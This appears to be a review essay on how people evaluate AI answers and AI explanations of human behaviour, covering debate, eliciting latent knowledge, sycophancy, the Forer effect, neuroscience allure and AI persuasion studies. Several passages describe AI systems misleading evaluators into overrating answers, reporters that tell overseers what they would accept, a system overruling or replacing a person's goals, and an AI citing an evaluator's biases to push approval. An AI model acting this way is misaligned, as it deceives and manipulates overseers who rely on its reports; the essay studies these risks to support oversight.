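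One such proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. It works only if people generally find true arguments more convincing than false ones. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) discuss two errors that could prevent this. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what you already believe.

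They tested simple forms of oversight on people who knew that an AI model was usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75 per cent of them right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a 3-point drop in accuracy on the questions it got right would cancel a 9-point gain on the others.

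In the second study, participants checked the model's longer answers by searching online, and some also received advice from the model on how to check them. With or without this advice, participants became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Searching for evidence in this way may therefore give people no more protection against false answers.

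Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study with more optimistic results, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that people may have done well simply by answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. But people may have had longer conversations about harder questions, which would also explain the lower accuracy. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the advantage of working together will shrink as models become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

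Both studies used a model from 2023, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current systems. They also tested only specific procedures, so they do not show that every form of oversight fails.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debate with simpler methods across many tasks. They used weaker language models in place of human judges, which makes large experiments much cheaper. But weaker models may not make the same mistakes as people, so these experiments can't measure how human biases affect debate. A validated model of human judgement could make such simulations more realistic if it reproduced the errors people make when they evaluate AI.

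### Telling evaluators what they would accept

A system that accurately models its evaluator could help developers correct her mistakes, but it could also learn to exploit them. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined a version of this problem in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021). In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond that people check through a camera. A thief might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that everything looks normal. The system may have internal information that the diamond is gone, which the developers want it to report.

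Developers could train a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions about what has happened, on cases where people think they know the answer. One kind of reporter would state what the system's internal information implies. Another would give the answer it predicts a person watching the camera footage would believe. In ordinary cases, both give the same answers.

Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and get 30 wrong because they missed something. A perfectly informed and truthful reporter would match 970 of the labels, but one that perfectly predicted people's beliefs would match all 1,000, so training would favour the second. If the developers kept only the 970 cases with correct labels, both reporters would match every label, and training could not favour either one.

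Lang and Forré's proposal could run into the same problem. Their second step looks for activity that predicts the evaluator's ratings, and a pattern representing "this code is secure" might predict them no better than one representing "the evaluator will think this code is secure". The two patterns might always occur together in the limited version of the model, but in the full version they would differ whenever the evaluator was wrong. Weights attached to the second pattern would then reproduce her mistakes, and the condition in Lang and Forré's theory for recovering her values would not hold.

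There is already evidence that training can make systems look better to evaluators than they are. Lang and Forré cite work by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating their answers to questions and programming tasks. The models need not have contained an explicit theory of the evaluators, because training that rewards approval can favour convincing wrong answers without one. The finding also leaves open whether a system with a detailed theory of its evaluators would mislead them more effectively.

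A further risk, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, is that a system might use its model of a person's errors as grounds for overruling her. They show that if a person is not fully rational, a system that tries to achieve her goals can do better by taking control of her choices. Under some assumptions, it can do better still by giving her new goals that are easier to satisfy. This theoretical result is about a system that only maximises its estimate of her goals. Developers could reduce the risk by using the model of her errors only to decide which evidence to show her before she rates an answer again.

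To catch a reporter that only predicts evaluators' beliefs, researchers could hide known faults in some programs and ask it whether those programs are secure. A reporter that said yes would fail, but one that passed might be truthful or might be predicting what the researchers, who know about the faults, believe. Several teams have found patterns in models' activity that predict whether a statement is true, and probes for these patterns might help. But researchers can test the probes only on statements whose truth they already know, and a pattern that matches the truth for those statements might match people's beliefs for others.

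## Whether people can judge explanations of themselves

An AI system that models its evaluator's errors could also describe those errors to her. She would probably first check whether the description fits what she knows about herself. People do the same with horoscopes and personality tests, and research on those judgments suggests that a sense of fit is weak evidence that a description is accurate.

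### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes how Bertram Forer gave a personality test to the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. A week later, each student received a typed description with their name on it. They did not know that all the descriptions were identical, or that most of the 13 statements came from an astrology book. One statement said the student sometimes had serious doubts about their decisions, and 38 of the 39 agreed.

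The students gave the description an average rating of 4.3 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics, on a scale from 0 to 5. They accepted an average of 10.2 of its statements as true. All but one rated the test itself at 4 or 5, and these ratings were not significantly related to how many statements they had accepted. One student accepted only five statements and gave the description a 2, but still gave the test a 4.

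Forer argued that people differ mainly in how strong their traits are, not in which traits they have. Someone who reads that she is critical of herself can easily remember examples, but she can't easily tell whether she is more self-critical than other people. An AI system could make the same kind of statement about our shopper, such as "you listen to experts but sometimes trust your instincts". She would probably agree, although it doesn't explain why she chose A.

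Forer did not give anyone a genuine description, so his study can't show whether students would have preferred one. They may also have trusted the description they received because it came from their teacher.

In "AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact" (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak report that people felt more heard when replies about their personal situations were written by AI than by other people. They felt less heard if they believed that the reply came from AI. A label can't change how well a reply describes someone, so these ratings partly measured something other than the quality of the description.

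"Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its responses higher in quality. Both papers show that people can value an account for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, though neither tested whether an AI system had correctly identified why someone acted as they did.

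### Irrelevant facts about the brain

An explanation can also seem better because it mentions the brain. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble imagining what others might not know, while the bad one just restated the finding. Some participants read versions with an added sentence that mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes but explained nothing further.

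The participants were 81 novices, 22 students taking a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations, but the irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad ones. It did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and they found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it.

In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues tested 385 students in four experiments. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the students' ratings of explanations more than irrelevant social science did, so the effect was not just due to length. Students who were better at analytical thinking were no less susceptible. Adding a picture of a brain made no further difference, which agrees with the ten experiments on nearly 2,000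 people in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013).

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) found a more mixed pattern. In its preregistered online study of 430 people, adding neuroscience to explanations raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. But in classroom experiments with 887 students over 14 years, all using a single finding, the good explanation scored higher without neuroscience (0.83) than with it (0.28) on a scale from −2 to 2. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments found a small average effect that varied a lot between studies. The effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they gave jury verdicts or judged how convincing something was.

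The small gap between good and bad explanations may matter more. In the online study, good explanations averaged 0.89 on a scale from −3 to 3, and mere restatements averaged 0.20. Even some experts rated restatements 2 or 3. People can therefore find an account satisfying even if it explains nothing, whether or not it mentions neuroscience.

### Trust in long explanations

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes earlier evidence that people prefer longer explanations. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether this preference leads people to trust language models too much. Their 301 participants read models' answers to exam or trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

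Participants overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. The models got only 50 to 63 per cent of the selected questions right, which may be worse than participants expected from experience.

That can't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The models' internal probabilities scored 75 to 78 per cent, but participants who read the standard explanations scored only 59 to 60 per cent.

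In a second experiment, some participants saw a long explanation and others saw only the answer with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The long explanations made people more confident but no better at identifying correct answers (54 per cent, against 57 per cent with the short phrase).

People's judgements improved when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so developers could reduce overtrust by having models express uncertainty more accurately. However, participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, and the models tested are now several generations old. Matching wording to confidence would also be harder for an explanation of a person, since a model can have high confidence that she will choose A without having a correct explanation of her choice.

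### What successful persuasion shows

If an AI system can change people's minds, it may seem to understand them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model, and rated the policy again. The researchers compared the changes with those after a chat about something non-political:

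| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinions | AI's lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence.

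The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants seemed largely unable to detect false claims. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

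These results show that AI can change what people say they believe and how much they give, but not that it can identify why a particular person holds a view. In the experiments on opinions, the researchers gave every model the same basic strategy of providing information, which could work without any theory of the individual. The AI still needed some knowledge of which arguments tend to work, since it matched trained debaters when it wrote no more than they did.

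Evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. A system could show that it understood someone by predicting, before a conversation, which argument would persuade her, provided that argument then worked better on her than arguments chosen for other people. Even this would show only what influences her opinion, not the mental steps involved.

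Among people who took part in a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers little protection to an evaluator who approves an AI system minutes after talking to it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention auditors' judgements among the decisions that a badly aligned system might try to influence.

### Illusions of understanding in science

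Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argue in "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" (2024) that scientists could make similar mistakes, and that AI may lead them to produce more while understanding less. A tool that predicts well may make researchers think they understand a phenomenon better than they do. They may also think they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those their tools can test (AutoCog, for example, could not test for effects of time pressure). And they may treat a tool as objective even though it reflects the viewpoints of its developers and training data.

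Messeri and Crockett worry most about whole fields relying on the same tools, because fewer researchers would then use other methods that might expose a shared mistake.

Jagadish and colleagues accept much of this in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, without replying directly to Messeri and Crockett. They say the central risk of automation is "persuasive-looking results that are scientifically hollow", and that realistic simulated behaviour can create an "illusion of mechanistic clarity". But they point out that research without AI is narrow too, because scientists tend to return to familiar experiments and types of model. An automated search can consider many more possibilities, look for theories that hold across tasks and populations, and keep a full record for others to audit.

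These are reasonable answers to the worry about shallow understanding, as long as researchers test the resulting theories on people and somebody reads the record. They are less convincing as answers to the worry about narrowness, because a system can examine thousands of theories and still leave out the same kind of theory every time.

### Checks that do not rely on a sense of fit

Researchers can write down what an explanation predicts before they collect the data, as AutoCog's developers did for diminishing sensitivity. Forer wanted several such predictions, chosen to distinguish one client from another. The main drawback is the work of finding cases where rival explanations disagree. Researchers will also have to set aside explanations that are too vague to predict anything, even though they might be true.

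Forer also mentioned matching, in which judges try to work out which description belongs to which person. For example, each student could receive their own description and three written for classmates, all without names, and try to pick their own. If they guessed, about 10 of 39 students would choose correctly, and they should do no better if the descriptions are generic. This method requires descriptions of several people that are similar in length and style and contain no identifying details, such as someone's job.

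Showing people explanations side by side does not ensure that they choose the better one. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes an experiment in which people usually picked the good explanation over the bad one, but not when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Asking people to pick out the explanation of their own behaviour also fails if they don't know what influenced them. The shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had affected them would probably have rejected the correct explanation. It is safer to have someone else match the explanations to records of what each person did.

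If the system that proposes an explanation also designs the test, it may choose one that the explanation is likely to pass. An outside tester could reduce this risk, but costs money and needs enough expertise to think of good alternatives. The tester may also need private information about the person. Another language model is cheaper, but it may have learned the same mistaken ideas from similar training text.

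New responses show whether an explanation works beyond the cases that suggested it, but even simple questions can require many of them. In the classroom experiments by Väth and colleagues, a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 ratings. They planned to recruit 1,000 people for their online study, but ran out of time at 584 and could use the data from only 430.

### When an AI system tells its overseer that she is biased

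Suppose an evaluator is about to reject a program, and the AI system that wrote it tells her she undervalues programs with short explanations. She may well recognise this in herself, since longer explanations seem to impress people in general. But her agreement doesn't show that the bias affected this decision, any more than the students' agreement showed that Forer had described them individually.

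A colleague could test the claim with 200 pairs of equally good programs, giving one program in each pair, chosen at random, a longer explanation. Without the bias, she should prefer the programs with longer explanations about half the time. If she really prefers them 60 per cent of the time, 200 pairs would give about an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, but 50 pairs would give less than a one in three chance. At five minutes per pair, 200 pairs would take her nearly 17 hours.

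She can't do this for every bias a system suggests, but sometimes she can remove the possible cause without finding out whether the claim is true. In this case, she could hide the explanations and rate the code again. If she still wants to reject the program, the length of its explanation is not the reason. This would not work for a program she can't understand without the explanation.

Even if tests confirm the bias, they don't show that the program is good. It might have a short explanation and still have a security hole. She should correct for the specific bias and not defer to the system more generally.

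She should also record when the system makes such claims. If it mentions her biases only when she is about to reject its work, it can push her towards approval even if every claim is true. A colleague could check for this by comparing how often the system mentions her biases before approvals and before rejections.

People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct claim because it is unwelcome. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found that people judged a neuroscience study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs, but criticised the identical study when the result did not. Memory can be self-serving too. Three weeks after Forer revealed his trick, he asked the students what ratings they had given, and eight of the 16 who had given the description top marks remembered a lower rating. An evaluator should therefore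 write down her judgements, and what result would change her mind, before anyone tests her.

### Whether mechanistic accounts would change how people see themselves

Sripada suggests that if researchers found correct explanations of how people think, and people accepted them, this could be one of AI's most important effects. He thinks people feel awe at the human mind partly because it is mysterious, and that it is unclear whether this awe would survive a full explanation of how the mind works.

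The blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) disagrees in *AI and Human Self-Understanding*. Some explanations make a thing less impressive, as when people learn that the 1960s chatbot ELIZA mostly repeated users' words back to them with small changes. But when researchers look inside modern AI models, they find about as much complexity as the models' behaviour suggests. Neuroskeptic had planned to argue that explanations of the human mind will probably also reveal as much complexity as human behaviour suggests.

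Neuroskeptic then decided that events had made the argument unnecessary. Some mathematicians responded with awe to reports that an AI system had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, although nobody doubts that the system is a machine. Neuroskeptic thinks the real threat to people's view of themselves is competition from more intelligent machines.

The example doesn't quite answer Sripada. People know that the AI system is a computer program, but they may not understand how it found the proof. Their awe shows that a machine can be impressive, but it doesn't show that they would still be impressed once they understood the machine.

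There is also little evidence that people feel threatened by explanations that refer to the brain. The students tested by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues liked explanations better when they mentioned the brain, and this preference did not depend on whether the students believed in free will or thought the mind was separate from the body. But those explanations were about small quirks of judgement, and people might react differently to an account of why they love someone or hold a moral belief. Their reaction would not show whether the account was true.
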